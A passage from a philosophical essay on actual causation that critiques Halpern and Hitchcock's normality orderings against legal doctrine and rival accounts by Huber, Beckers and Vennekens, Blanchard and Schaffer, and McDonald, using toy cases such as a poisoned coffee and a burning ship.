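Each witness removes one person's fault and keeps the other's. Under the guideline for the coffee story, the two witnesses in each version would be incomparable, because each has the more typical value for a different variable. To rank them, we have to say which fault is more typical, Anne's or Bob's.

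The law's scale of *mens rea*, or guilty mind, allows such a comparison. It has four grades: reasonable behavior, negligence (the person should have known of the risk), recklessness (the person knew of it and acted anyway) and intent to harm. Halpern and Hitchcock treat worse states of mind as less typical, so they rank BC = 1 as the most typical of the three faults, then AN = 1, then BM = 1.

When Bob is careless, the witness for Anne's negligence contains only his carelessness, and the witness for his carelessness contains only her negligence. The first witness is more normal, so her negligence is the better cause. When Bob is malicious, the witness for her negligence contains his malice, which is the least typical fault. The witness for his malice contains only her negligence, so it is more normal, and his malice is the better cause.

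The scale supports the second ranking but not the first. If Bob should have noticed the gasoline, he was negligent, in the same grade as Anne. If a reasonable person would have missed it too, he was not at fault, and "careless" is the wrong word. The example works without the first ranking. If we treat the two kinds of negligence as equally typical, Anne and Bob are equally good causes in the first version, and Bob's malice is still the better cause in the second. This also fits the law better, since the Kentucky court held that each of two negligent people can be liable for the whole injury.

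Halpern and Hitchcock expect most of their results to carry over to other definitions of causation, but they name this example as a likely exception. When we test Anne's negligence under the 2001 version of the HP definition, we can suppose that Bob has no malice and throws his cigarette anyway. With no gasoline on the ground, this is an ordinary world in which nobody is at fault, so Anne's negligence would be the better cause even when Bob is in fact malicious. The 2005 version rules this out because it requires the fire to occur when we remove only Bob's malice, and without malice he doesn't throw the cigarette.

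### A cause that the law excludes

Anne's negligence remains a cause in Halpern and Hitchcock's theory even when Bob is malicious. A world where she is careful is more normal than the actual one, so her negligence passes the normality threshold. Under the legal doctrine, however, she did not cause the fire.

The threshold rarely rules out a wrongful act that was a but-for cause, since removing a wrong usually makes a world more normal. Suppose a streetcar driver speeds early in his journey and so arrives at a certain spot just as a tree falls on the car, injuring a passenger. The law treats this as a coincidence and does not hold his speeding responsible for the injury. But a world in which he keeps to the speed limit is more normal than the actual one, so his speeding passes the threshold.

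If Anne's and Bob's negligence are equally typical, counting only the best causes matches the legal doctrine in both versions. Both are causes when Bob is careless, and only his malice is a cause when he is malicious. But this rule ignores the order of events. Suppose Bob maliciously leaves a burning cigarette on the ground, and Anne then negligently spills gasoline on it. His malice is still the worse fault, so the rule would clear Anne. Under the legal doctrine, Bob's act can't break the chain between Anne's act and the fire, because he acted first.

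### From a lit match to a suicide

The law also limits responsibility for remote consequences when the causal chain has no sudden break. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a lit match aboard a ship ignites a cask of rum, the ship burns, the insurer Lloyd's suffers a large loss, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. They report that his widow sued and the court ruled that the match was not a cause of his death.

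Their model has nine variables. M is 1 if someone lights the match, R if there is rum nearby, RI if the rum ignites, F if there is other flammable material near the rum, and SD if the ship is destroyed. LI is 1 if Lloyd's insures the ship, LL if Lloyd's suffers a loss, EU if the executive is mentally unstable, and ES if he kills himself. All nine are 1 in the actual world. After the match is lit, each event in the chain requires the previous event and one other condition. The rum ignites if someone lights the match near it, so RI = min(M, R). The burning rum destroys the ship if there is other material to feed the fire, so SD = min(RI, F). The ship's destruction costs Lloyd's money if Lloyd's insured it, so LL = min(SD, LI). The loss leads to the suicide if the executive is unstable, so ES = min(LL, EU).

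Halpern and Hitchcock take 0 to be the typical value of M, R, F, LI and EU. The table lists which of these conditions are present in the actual world and in the best witness for each link. Halpern and Hitchcock compare only the match and the insurer's loss, but the same method works for the two links in between.

| World | Atypical conditions present | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| actual world | match, rum, other flammable material, insurance, instability | 5 |
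| witness for the match | rum, other flammable material, insurance, instability | 4 |
| best witness for the rum igniting | other flammable material, insurance, instability | 3 |
| best witness for the ship's destruction | insurance, instability | 2 |
| best witness for the insurer's loss | instability | 1 |

The suicide depends on the match only if all four other conditions are present, so any contingency we use to test the match must keep them. But once Lloyd's has suffered its loss, the suicide depends only on the executive's state of mind, so we can test the loss in a world with no match, rum, other flammable material or insurance. We can rank the witnesses without comparing how typical different variables are, because each witness has all the atypical conditions of the next most normal one and one more. The match is a cause of the suicide, but a much weaker one than the loss.

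Causation weakens here because the earlier links depend on more abnormal circumstances, not because they are further from the effect. If the other four conditions were all typical, the match and the loss would be equally good causes, however long the chain.

The same method gives an odd result for the executive's instability. The instability makes a difference only if Lloyd's suffers its loss, and under the 2005 definition we can't keep the loss while removing the events that led to it. The best witness for the instability therefore contains four atypical conditions: the match, the rum, the other flammable material and the insurance. The best witness for the match has just as many, although most people would surely think the executive's state of mind had more to do with his suicide than the match did.

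The weakening also depends on the definition of causation. Halpern's modified definition of 2015 holds variables fixed only at their actual values, so the witness for the insurer's loss becomes a world where an insured ship burns but Lloyd's loses nothing. This world has all five atypical conditions and also violates an equation, so it is less normal than the actual world. The threshold therefore excludes the loss as a cause, but the match still counts as one.

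### Sensitive causes and long chains

Halpern and Hitchcock connect this weakening to what David Lewis called sensitive causation. Lewis imagines writing a strong letter of recommendation that wins someone a university job. The runner-up takes a job elsewhere and displaces another candidate, who goes to a third university, meets a spouse there and has a child, who later dies. Lewis accepts that his letter was a cause of the death, but a highly sensitive one, because it led to the death only through an elaborate set of circumstances. James Woodward calls such causes unstable. If the circumstances had been slightly different, the death would not have happened or would not have depended on the letter.

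Normality captures only part of this idea. Losing one job, taking another and meeting a spouse at work are all ordinary events, but the letter's connection to the death is fragile because it depended on so many particular events. An ordering that treats all these events as typical would not make the letter a weaker cause than the later events.

Moore has proposed instead that causation weakens with the number of events in the chain. Beebee (2013), in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, objects that we can't count events in the way this requires. A wedding contains vows and hymns, and a hymn contains verses, so there is no natural place to stop dividing. She adds that Moore wants causation to fade out within a single streetcar journey, yet a tribunal in New Zealand hears Maori claims about government actions as far back as 1840.

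Moore also replaces the idea of an intervening cause with the number of events. But Bob's cigarette starts the fire through the same events whether he is malicious or careless, so the number of events can't explain why his motive matters, while a normality ordering can. A normality ordering also avoids the problem of counting events, because a model has a fixed list of variables. However, it only ranks causes within one model. Beebee argues that courts also need to compare causal strength between cases, for instance to decide whether a worker's exposure to asbestos is closer to his illness than the driver's speeding is to the passenger's injury.

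### What happened in Regina v. Faulkner

Halpern and Hitchcock attribute the story of the match to *Regina v. Faulkner*, an Irish case of 1877, but the facts of the real case were different. The University of Minnesota Law Library summarizes them in *Regina v. Cunningham*, a guide to a later English decision. Robert Faulkner was a sailor on the *Zemindar*, which was carrying rum, sugar and cotton to Liverpool. He bored a hole in a cask to steal some rum, lit a match to see how to plug the hole, and set the rum on fire. The ship was lost, but another ship rescued the passengers and crew.

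Faulkner was convicted of arson and appealed. The extracts from the judgments in Justia's *Regina v. Faulkner* show that the court quashed the conviction because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether Faulkner acted maliciously. Nobody disputed that the match caused the fire. Neither source mentions an insurer's loss, a suicide or a widow's claim, and a criminal appeal about arson would not have decided such a claim. The longer chain still works as an imaginary example, but the case is not evidence that courts treat causation as weakening along a chain.

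Other legal rules fit the proposed explanation poorly. Under the "thin-skulled man" rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defendant who injures someone with an unusually fragile skull is liable for the full harm. However abnormal the victim's condition is, it does not excuse the defendant because it existed before he acted, though an abnormal event afterward may excuse him. In the ship example, the rum, the other flammable material and the insurance were all in place before the match was lit, yet under the ordering each of them weakens the case for calling the match a cause.

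### Whether the scale of fault is independent

A jury can apply the scale of *mens rea* without first deciding what caused the harm, and lawyers did not devise the scale to support a theory of actual causation. The evidence about Duerr's cigar and his threat bears on his motive, whichever act we blame for the explosion. The scale therefore meets Halpern and Hitchcock's requirement that we be able to tell whether someone broke a norm before judging causation. It also leaves the modeler less freedom than the orderings for the flowers did, except in ranking Bob's carelessness above Anne's negligence.

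But the scale is not independent of the legal verdict. Under the doctrine of intervening causes, a malicious act breaks the causal chain and a negligent one does not, so an ordering based on the same distinction will favor Bob's malice over Anne's negligence as a cause. This shows that the framework can represent part of the doctrine, but not that judges developed the doctrine by comparing how normal different worlds are.

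The Kentucky court reasoned instead from what the railroad company could have foreseen. In that case, malice was both worse than carelessness and harder to foresee. If the company had known about Duerr's threat, his malice would rank the same on the scale of fault, but the court's reason for excusing the company would be weaker. However, the court also said that nobody is bound to anticipate other people's crimes.

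Defenders and critics of the doctrine also disagree about whether it concerns causation at all. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré reports that defenders trace the doctrine to common sense. Critics reply that courts are really deciding whom to hold liable. If the critics are right, a scale of fault matches the verdicts because both are about blame.

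Experiments on people without legal training would be better evidence. Halpern and Hitchcock compare Anne with the assistant in the pen experiment, whose causal rating rose when the professor was no longer breaking a rule. A similar experiment could vary Bob's motive and who acted first, and ask participants how far Anne caused the fire. An ordering based on fault would gain support if Bob's malice lowered Anne's rating even when he acted before her. If his malice lowered it only when he acted after her, people's judgments would match the legal doctrine more closely than the ordering does.

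## Building an ordering of worlds from judgments about single variables

The model of the burning ship has nine two-valued variables and therefore 2⁹ = 512 worlds. We compared only five of them, but a complete normality ordering covers all 512. A model with n two-valued variables has 2ⁿ worlds. For n = 50, that is more than a quadrillion, too many for anyone to rank one at a time.

In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, Halpern and Hitchcock treat the size of the ordering as a problem for their own theory, which is meant to describe how people judge causes. People can't use an ordering that is too large to remember. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a doctor who considers only five variables: a patient's headache, stress, constricted blood vessels, aspirin and a blow to the head. Even these give 32 worlds, which can be ranked without ties in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.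 They propose building the ordering from judgments about one variable at a time.

### Borrowing from Bayesian networks

Probabilities raise the same problem, and Bayesian networks are the standard solution. A Bayesian network is a graph with arrows running to each variable from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. Each variable has a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Once we know the values of a variable's parents, only its descendants, the variables we can reach from it by following arrows, can provide more information about it. We can therefore find the probability of a whole world by multiplying one entry from each table. With 50 binary variables and at most three parents each, every table has at most eight rows, so the network needs at most 400 rows.

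Halpern and Hitchcock replace the probabilities with degrees of typicality, which need not be numbers and may be incomparable. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a graph of which variables affect what is typical for which others.
2. For each variable, state which values are more typical, given each combination of its parents' values.
3. Describe each world by a list with one degree of typicality per variable.
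4. Count world s as at least as normal as world s′ if, for every entry in the list for s′, the list for s has an entry at least as typical. If this holds in neither direction, the worlds are incomparable.

Halpern showed in 2001 that the reasoning behind Bayesian networks doesn't require probabilities, only operations that behave enough like addition and multiplication. For ranking functions, taking the smaller of two ranks replaces addition, and adding ranks replaces multiplication. Halpern and Hitchcock show that one can also define suitable operations for any partial preorder.

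Two rules, which apply unless the modeler says otherwise, reduce the modeler's work further. Under *Normal Causality*, a variable typically takes the value its equation gives, so the causal model already supplies most of the tables. Under *Minimality*, degrees of typicality for different variables are incomparable.

### The dry forest in full

In the dry forest, FF = max(L, M). The modeler supplies the judgments that lightning typically doesn't strike and that people typically don't drop lit matches. Normal Causality adds that a fire typically occurs when there is lightning or a match, and typically doesn't when there is neither. Because of Minimality, we compare worlds variable by variable. One world is more normal than another if the other has all of its departures from what is typical and at least one more.

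| World (L, M, FF) | Departures from what is typical | Less normal worlds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0) | none | all the others |
| (1, 0, 1) | lightning | (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) |
| (0, 1, 1) | match | (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1) | fire from nothing | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | lightning, match | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | lightning, no fire despite it | (1, 1, 0) |
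| (0, 1, 0) | match, no fire despite it | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | lightning, match, no fire despite them | none |

Two judgments and one equation rank 19 of the 28 pairs of worlds and leave the other nine incomparable. The witness (0, 0, 0) is more normal than (1, 1, 1), the actual world on the night of the fire, so the lightning and the match both remain causes.

The modeler can also compare how typical the values of different variables are. Suppose the modeler ranks them, from most to least typical, as M = 0, L = 0, L = 1, M = 1, because arson is a crime. A fire started by lightning is then more normal than one started by a match, as Halpern and Hitchcock intend.

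But their comparison rule also makes the lightning fire (1, 0, 1) exactly as normal as the quiet forest (0, 0, 0). The lightning fire's list contains M = 0, which is more typical than L = 0, so that one entry covers both M = 0 and L = 0 in the quiet forest's list. On a day when nothing happens, the absence of lightning would therefore pass the normality threshold as a cause of the absence of fire. We can avoid this by letting each entry cover only one entry in the other list.

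A lawyer could defend an ordering built this way one variable at a time, without having to ask the jury to compare whole worlds. To show that a defendant's match caused a forest fire, she might argue that nobody could have foreseen lightning, that a statute forbade fires at that time of year, and that a match dropped in dry wood typically starts a fire.

### Orderings that also decide counterfactuals

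Unlike Halpern and Hitchcock, Menzies and Huber let normality help decide which counterfactuals are true. Menzies evaluates counterfactuals in the worlds closest to how a system normally behaves, which need not include the actual world. So "if A had happened, C would have happened" can be false even if A and C both happened.

Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, tries to recover the equations from the ordering. He thinks a theory of causation should not need two basic notions, especially when one of them, normality, seems partly subjective. He reads a ranking function as an objective measure of distance between worlds. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in all the lowest-ranked worlds where A holds. Two constraints make the ranks agree with the equations:

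- *Focus on actuality.* If one world differs from the actual world in some exogenous variables, and another differs in those and more, the first has the lower rank.
- *Respect for the equations.* Take the equations that each of two worlds violates, and ignore any that both violate. The first world has the lower rank if each of its remaining violations has a remaining violation upstream of it in the second world, but not the other way around.

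The first constraint has priority, so the second applies only to worlds with the same exogenous values. Hitchcock illustrates the reason with an example in which lightning is exogenous and F = L, so a fire starts if and only if lightning strikes. Lightning has in fact struck. If there had been no fire, there would still have been lightning, because the fire does not influence the lightning.

In the illustrative ranks below, the third column represents typicality, with lightning adding 1 to a world's rank and a violation of the equation adding 2. On these ranks, the most normal world without a fire has no lightning, which is the wrong answer. Huber fixes this by raising the rank of every world that differs from the actual one in an exogenous variable. Here we add 4, one more than the highest rank, to the ranks of the worlds without lightning, then subtract 1 from all the ranks so that the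 lowest is 0.

| L | F | Rank by typicality | Rank after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The closest world without a fire now has lightning. Huber proves that ranks meeting both constraints give the same answers as the equations to every counterfactual the HP definition uses. They also give answers to some counterfactuals that the definition's language can't express. For example, if there had been no lightning or no match, the dry forest would still have burned, because the closest such worlds lack only one of the two. The original ranks remain available for the normality threshold, so one ranking function can be used for both counterfactuals and the threshold.

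Huber also noticed the tie in Halpern's ranks for the unpoisoned coffee. He fixes this by comparing the witness with the most normal world in which the variables in the contingency keep their actual values. For the antidote, this is the world with neither poison nor antidote, which has rank 0. The witness has rank 1, so the antidote is not a cause. But if poisoning and adding antidotes are both typical, both worlds have rank 1 and the antidote is a cause again.

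Requiring the ordering to respect the equations causes more trouble in the case of the assassin who has a backup. The witness for her act is a world in which neither of them acts. This violates the backup's equation, so the witness has a higher rank than the actual world. Huber accepts that it is less typical for neither to act than for the backup to step in. But the witness then fails even his repaired threshold, so the assassin's act does not count as a cause of the death. Halpern and Hitchcock avoided this by making an exception for the backup's equation. Huber's constraint has no exceptions, so he would have to add a variable for whether the backup was ready.

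Halpern and Hitchcock's main counterexample was the professor who ignores the chair's policy on pens. Huber replies that the policy concerns what the professor ought to do, and that only what is typical has to respect the equations. Since the professor would take a pen despite the policy, taking one is the more typical act. This keeps Huber's theory consistent, but the ordering no longer includes the norm that explained why people blamed the professor for the shortage. Explaining people's ratings would require a second ordering for norms, which is the kind of addition Huber wanted to avoid.

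### A contest with a ten-sided die

Beckers and Joost Vennekens make the opposite criticism, that the ordering contains too little. In *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, they argue that Halpern and Hitchcock should separate frequencies from norms and use numbers for the frequencies.

The main example is a contest. You throw a ten-sided die, and if it lands on 1, you win a car. If not, you get 100 more throws and win only if none of them lands on 1. If your first throw lands on 1, surely that throw caused you to win.

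To make the win depend on the first throw, we need a witness world in which that throw doesn't land on 1 and a later throw does. Landing on 1 is atypical for any throw, so this witness replaces one atypical result with another. Beckers and Vennekens call it less normal than the actual world, while Halpern and Hitchcock's guideline makes the two worlds incomparable. Either way, the witness is not at least as normal as the actual world, so the first throw does not count as a cause, even though anyone who misses on the first throw is almost certain to lose.

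Dropping the threshold does not fully solve the problem. The most probable witness, in which the second throw lands on 1, has a probability of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Beckers and Vennekens conclude that we should add up the probabilities of all the ways of losing instead of looking for the most probable one.

The example also exposes a weakness in ordering worlds by judgments about single variables. Each later throw typically lands above 1, so a run of 100 such throws contains nothing atypical, even though the chance of such a run is about 1 in 38,000. Halpern and Hitchcock could replace the 100 variables with a single variable for whether all the later throws succeed, and its typical value would be that they don't. The first throw would then pass the threshold, but the verdict would depend on how finely the modeler divides the series.

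A second example, which Beckers and Vennekens present abstractly, tests the combination of the threshold with Normal Causality. Suppose the power fails, a backup generator starts, as it does in every outage, and the lights stay on. The only witness for the generator is an outage in which it doesn't start, which violates the generator's equation. The combination therefore implies that the generator did not cause the lights to stay on, which Beckers and Vennekens rightly call absurd.

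Their replacement uses CP-logic, a language of causal laws that give the probability of each possible effect under stated conditions. A law can also include a norm, a second probability for how often an event ought to happen. The strength of C as a cause of E is:

(probability that E fails to occur if we prevent C) × (probability that C fails to occur)

C is a cause if the product is above 0. Where the modeler has supplied norms, they replace ordinary probabilities in both factors. In the first factor, each other chance event also keeps its actual result, unless C and E could both have occurred with a different result for that event and without anything new happening.

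In the contest, the first factor is almost 1 and the second is 0.9, so the strength is about 0.9. If any number from 1 to 6 wins on the first throw, the strength falls to about 0.4. The threshold, by contrast, would exclude such a throw because winning on it is typical. If the chance of an outage is 10%, the generator's strength is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9.

In the pen example, Beckers and Vennekens assume that the professor takes a pen with probability 0.7 and the assistant with probability 0.8. If we set the professor's norm at 0.1, the professor's strength is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and the assistant's is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, which matches the order of the ratings.

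The measure does worse in the version where one person taking a pen is enough to cause the shortage. The shortage then disappears only if neither takes a pen, so the strength is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the professor and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the assistant. The best-witness rule also gave a tie here. Without the norm, both strengths would be 0.06, so forbidding the professor to take a pen makes his act a stronger cause. But in the experiments by Icard and colleagues, people gave a lower rating to an event that broke a rule when either event was enough. Using numbers and separate norms therefore solves the problem of the die but doesn't account for these experimental results.

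### Ranking contexts or restricting witnesses

In *Actual Causality*, Halpern also considers ordering contexts instead of worlds. The forest fire model has eight worlds but only four contexts. The equations determine one world for each context, so an ordering of contexts directly ranks only the worlds that obey the equations.

That is enough for the dry forest, where the witness is what happens in the context without lightning or a match. But no context produces the witness for the assassin with a backup, because the backup acts whenever the assassin doesn't. That case needs either a further rule for comparing the witness with the contexts or an added variable for the backup's readiness.

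Halpern and Pass instead make the set of admissible witnesses a parameter of the definition. Their witnesses are sentences, which do the work that contingencies did earlier. A is a cause of B relative to a chosen set of sentences if:

- A and B are both true.
- The set contains a true sentence τ such that, if A were false and τ were still true, B would be false.
- No weaker claim than A also meets the second condition.

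If the set contains only statements of variables' values, joined by "and", the definition gives the same verdicts in causal models as Halpern's modified definition of 2015. Allowing "or" as well can change these verdicts. When Suzy's rock shatters the bottle, it is true that Suzy's rock didn't hit it or Billy's rock didn't hit it. Halpern and Pass allow us to keep this sentence true by supposing that neither rock hits. If Billy doesn't throw and neither rock hits, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw becomes a cause. If "or" could be used without limits, every true claim would be a cause.

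Halpern and Pass's example of a ticking bomb shows that no single choice of sentences suits every case. Bob could disarm the bomb by entering a 100-digit code, but he runs away and it explodes. The HP definition counts his running away as a cause, because he could have entered the right code. Halpern and Pass also apply their definition to models that specify what Bob would have done if he had stayed. If the set contains no sentences with "or", his running away is a cause only if he would have entered the right code. He presumably would not have, since he didn't know it. That verdict seems better for a 100-digit code, but for a one-digit code they find the HP verdict more reasonable. A normality ordering could treat the two codes differently, since correctly guessing 100 digits is far less typical than correctly guessing one, but the modeler would have to decide how unlikely a correct guess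 can be and still count.

### What the modeler can still choose

Building an ordering from judgments about single variables rules out almost all possible orderings. There are more than 640 million partial preorders on the eight worlds of the dry forest. Under the two default rules, the modeler chooses only how the values of L compare and how the values of M compare. For each variable, either value can be more typical, or the two can be tied or incomparable, which leaves 4 × 4 = 16 orderings.

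But these few orderings can still allow every verdict. In the flowers example, the hot weather passes the threshold if cool weather is at least as typical, and the neighbor's omission passes if watering is at least as typical as not watering, so all four combinations of verdicts remain possible. Building the ordering this way changes the kind of claim one has to defend. Someone who wants to blame the neighbor must argue that she would typically water the flowers, and an opponent can ask about her promise or past behavior.

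The rules also settle some choices between ties and incomparability. Under Minimality, the antidote's witness is incomparable with the actual world unless the modeler gives a reason to compare poison with antidote. In the election, switching one vote changes only one voter's variable, and we can judge both of its values equally typical, so the two worlds can tie. Nappo's train at the red light is harder because 225 and 250 km/h are also values of a single variable, and Minimality covers only comparisons between different variables. The modeler can still choose between a tie and incomparability in that case.

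Exceptions to Normal Causality restore more of the modeler's freedom. Halpern and Hitchcock say the default rules are useful only if exceptions are rare, but they set no limit on when a modeler may add one. The backup assassin example needs an exception in the three-variable model, and a modeler could add others whenever a verdict looks wrong. If modelers had to include a variable for whatever explains the exception, such as the backup's readiness, an opponent would at least have a fact to dispute.

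## The antidote case without a normality ordering

In the first coffee story, Bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. Adding a variable for what an antidote does keeps the antidote from counting as a cause, without any need to rank worlds by normality. One can then say that the original model was poor because it lacked this variable. Similarly, in the story of the backup assassin, adding a variable for the backup's readiness made an exception to the general rules unnecessary.

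### A variable for neutralized poison

As before, A is 1 if Assassin poisons the coffee, B is 1 if Bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS is 1 if Victim survives. Let PN be 1 if the antidote neutralizes poison in the coffee. The equations become:

PN = min(A, B)
VS = max(1 − A, PN)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the old equation, VS = max(1 − A, B), so poison and antidote affect survival as they did before. In the actual world, A = 0, B = 1, PN = 0 and VS = 1.

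Survival still depends on the antidote only if we suppose that Assassin poisons the coffee. Victim then dies without the antidote, which satisfies AC2(a). But AC2(b) requires Victim to survive with the antidote even when we return PN to its actual value, which is 0 because there was nothing to neutralize. With A = 1 and PN = 0, Victim dies, so the antidote is not a cause. We can't change this result by treating PN as off the path, since the antidote affects survival only through PN. The HP definition excluded Billy's throw in the same way.

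Halpern calls this "arguably a better solution" than the ordering and credits the suggestion to his paper with Hitchcock. The verdict no longer depends on how often assassins poison people, because even if they did so every day, this antidote would have had nothing to counteract. Assassin's restraint is also a cause of survival again, which it wasn't under the ordering. If the coffee is poisoned, the same equations make the antidote a but-for cause.

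### What extra variables can replace

The stronger AC2(b) in the 2005 version of Halpern's definition keeps A's loading of B's gun from counting as a cause of the prisoner's death. The 2001 version gives the same result if the model includes a variable for whether B fires the gun that A loaded. More generally, Halpern proved that whenever the 2005 version rejects a single cause that the 2001 version accepts, adding variables to the model can make the 2001 version reject it too. These additions are conservative, meaning that they don't change how any original variable responds to interventions on the others.

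However, the variables that Halpern adds in his proof can be odd. In the prisoner's case, the new variable is 1 only if A loads, B shoots and C doesn't shoot, so it is 0 whenever C shoots. Halpern has no similar theorem for normality. He suspects that an ordering solves some cases that no number of extra variables would.

He is right, and the definitions show that these are cases where an outcome depends on a single event when we hold some other variables at their actual values. Conservative additions preserve every counterfactual about the original variables, so this dependence remains. AC2(b) can't fail either, because it only returns variables to the values they already had. The event therefore remains a cause however many variables we add.

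This covers every but-for cause, including a neighbor's failure to water the flowers when nobody had asked the neighbor to. It also covers the antidote in the staged rescue, where survival depends on the antidote if we hold the poison at its actual value of 1. The antidote in unpoisoned coffee is different because survival depends on it only under a contingency that adds a poison that wasn't there.

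### Blanchard and Schaffer's rules

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, reject defaults altogether. Nappo quotes a draft in which they object that defaults force the modeler to make unclear choices before there is even a model to use, and that these choices don't seem to matter in the end. They would rather put the effort into choosing an apt model, one suitable for reading off what caused what. McDonald and other sources attribute these rules to them, in addition to the requirement that a model be accurate:

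- *Exclusivity:* the values of a variable rule one another out.
- *Exhaustivity:* those values cover every way the event could have gone.
- *Distinctness:* different variables represent events that are logically and conceptually independent, and neither event is part of the other.
- *Serious possibilities:* the model represents only possibilities worth taking seriously.
- *Essential structure:* the model includes enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation.
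- *Stability:* adding more variables should not overturn the verdicts.

Almost everyone in this literature accepts exclusivity, exhaustivity and distinctness. The rule about essential structure excludes the three-variable coffee model, because the model omits whether the antidote neutralized anything. Nappo says that Blanchard and Schaffer offer their approach as a heuristic. If two stories have matching models but call for different verdicts, one should suspect that at least one model is inadequate.

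McDonald agrees that the coffee model is inadequate but objects that the rule doesn't specify which structure is essential, or why. If we can tell only by checking whether the model gives the verdict we expected, the rule explains nothing about causation. Blanchard and Schaffer concede that the idea they rely on, that one shouldn't use impoverished models, is vague.

### Evident mediation

McDonald's replacement is based on how a new variable would change the equations around it. Suppose only Suzy throws a rock (X = 1) and a window shatters (Z = 1), with the equation Z = X. If we add a variable W for her rock hitting the window, the equations become W = X and Z = W. X no longer appears in the equation for Z, so W *fully mediates* between X and Z. A model can leave such variables out, and has to, because countless events occur between a throw and a shattering.

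Neutralization, PN, depends on A, but A also stays in the equation for survival, VS = max(1 − A, PN). PN therefore *partially mediates* between A and VS. Under McDonald's requirement of *Evident Mediation*, an apt model includes every event that would partially mediate between two of its variables if added, provided that the larger model would still be accurate.

Her reason is that some dependence appears only when we hold fixed an event that depends on the cause. When the antidote is in the coffee, only if we suppose that no neutralization takes place does Victim's survival depend on whether Assassin adds poison. The HP definition and related theories identify causes by holding such events fixed, which is possible only if the model includes them.

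The requirement applies once the model includes both the poison and the antidote. If Bodyguard had added no antidote, a model with variables only for poison and survival would be complete, because no poison would be neutralized whether or not Assassin acted. The same reasoning handles Hall's example of a neighborhood patrol on a night when nobody attempts a burglary. A variable for whether the patrol stops a burglary partially mediates between the threat and the family's peaceful sleep. Once the model includes this variable, the patrol is a cause of their sleep only on nights when it stops someone.

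McDonald's example of two rocks that hit a window at the same instant has the same equation as the dry forest. Billy's rock hits the window whether or not Suzy throws, so a variable for that hit only fully mediates between his throw and the shattering, and we can leave it out. Both throws remain causes. The lightning and the match likewise remain causes if each starts its own blaze. But if the lightning had already burned the spot where the match landed, we would need a variable for whether the match ignited anything, and the match would no longer be a cause. We can therefore distinguish the forest from the coffee by their models, without adding a norm.

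Evident Mediation also helps with Halpern's result that verdicts can alternate forever as one adds variables. Suppose there is a second possible assassin, who also adds no poison, so A₂ = 0. Victim survives if each dose is either absent or neutralized:

VS = min(max(1 − A, PN), max(1 − A₂, B))

This model has no variable for neutralizing the second dose. We can therefore suppose that the second assassin acts, which makes the antidote a cause again. Adding the missing variable makes the antidote a non-cause, adding a third assassin makes it a cause, and so on. Evident Mediation stops this sequence without Halpern's assumption about normality, because a model that includes another assassin must also include the neutralization of that assassin's dose. McDonald thinks her requirement will probably make the stability rule unnecessary, and it does in this case.

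### Whether the verdict chooses the variables

A modeler can choose the variables, as well as the ordering, after learning the verdict. Halpern discusses Weslake's example of a lamp with three switches, A, B and C, each with positions −1, 0 and 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. In the actual case, A is at 1 and the other two are at −1. The HP definition counts A's position as a cause of the lamp being on, because if we move B to 1, the lamp is on with A at 1 and off with A at 0. Yet A seems to have nothing to do with the lamp being on, since B and C are already in the same position.

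Halpern avoids this by adding variables for whether at least two switches share each position. However, with three switches and three positions, two switches share a position exactly when some position is empty, so one could instead add variables for whether each position is empty.

| Variables added for each position | The lamp is on if | Is A's position a cause? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | at least two switches match | yes |
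| whether at least two switches are in it | some position has at least two | no |
| whether it is empty | some position is empty | yes |

Halpern treats the last two rows as different stories with different causal intuitions, and says that the added variables need not correspond to anything physical. If they don't, we have only our intuitions about the story to decide which variables to add. If they represented parts of the wiring, we could open the lamp to find out which to add. The distinctness rule doesn't help if the variables only redescribe the switches, because it then excludes both sets and leaves A's position as a cause.

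Evident Mediation leaves less room for this because anyone who says that a variable is missing has to name an event. Still, McDonald admits that we check whether a model meets the requirement partly by seeing whether it reproduces our causal intuitions. She replies that what makes a model apt is separate from how we find out whether it is, and that someone who rejects a model's verdict should have to name the missing event. This is a good reply for the coffee, because a chemist could determine whether the antidote neutralized any poison without first deciding what saved Victim. Halpern and Hitchcock set the same standard for norms.

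Deciding what counts as possible is harder. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* returns to the engineer who flips a railway switch. If there could only have been one train, the two tracks can't both be occupied, so they can't have separate variables, and the flip is not a cause of the train's arrival. If there could have been another train, the tracks can have separate variables and the flip is a cause.

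The modeler has to make a similar allowance for the neutralization variable. Some philosophers require every combination of a model's values to be possible. One combination has the antidote neutralizing poison when Assassin adds none, which is possible only if someone else could have poisoned the coffee. To get the expected verdicts in both stories, the modeler therefore has to allow for another poisoner but not for another train.

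McDonald calls a set of such background possibilities a modal profile. In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, she argues that a model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities, which creates a problem for existing theories based on causal models. In *Actual Causation* (2022), she accepts that causation itself is therefore relative to a modal profile. This need not bring in moral or social norms, but it gives the modeler another parameter to set, which is what Blanchard and Schaffer disliked about defaults.

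### The staged rescue again

Adding a variable for neutralization doesn't stop the antidote from counting as a cause in the staged rescue, where the colleague adds poison only in response to the antidote. Blanchard and Schaffer reply that, with the variable added, the model at least no longer matches the model of the backup assassin story. A better definition of causation might then give different verdicts on the two cases.

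But the match returns if we make the backup's poison work so fast that the first assassin's poison takes effect only if the backup adds none.

| | Staged rescue | Backup with a faster poison |
| --- | --- | --- |
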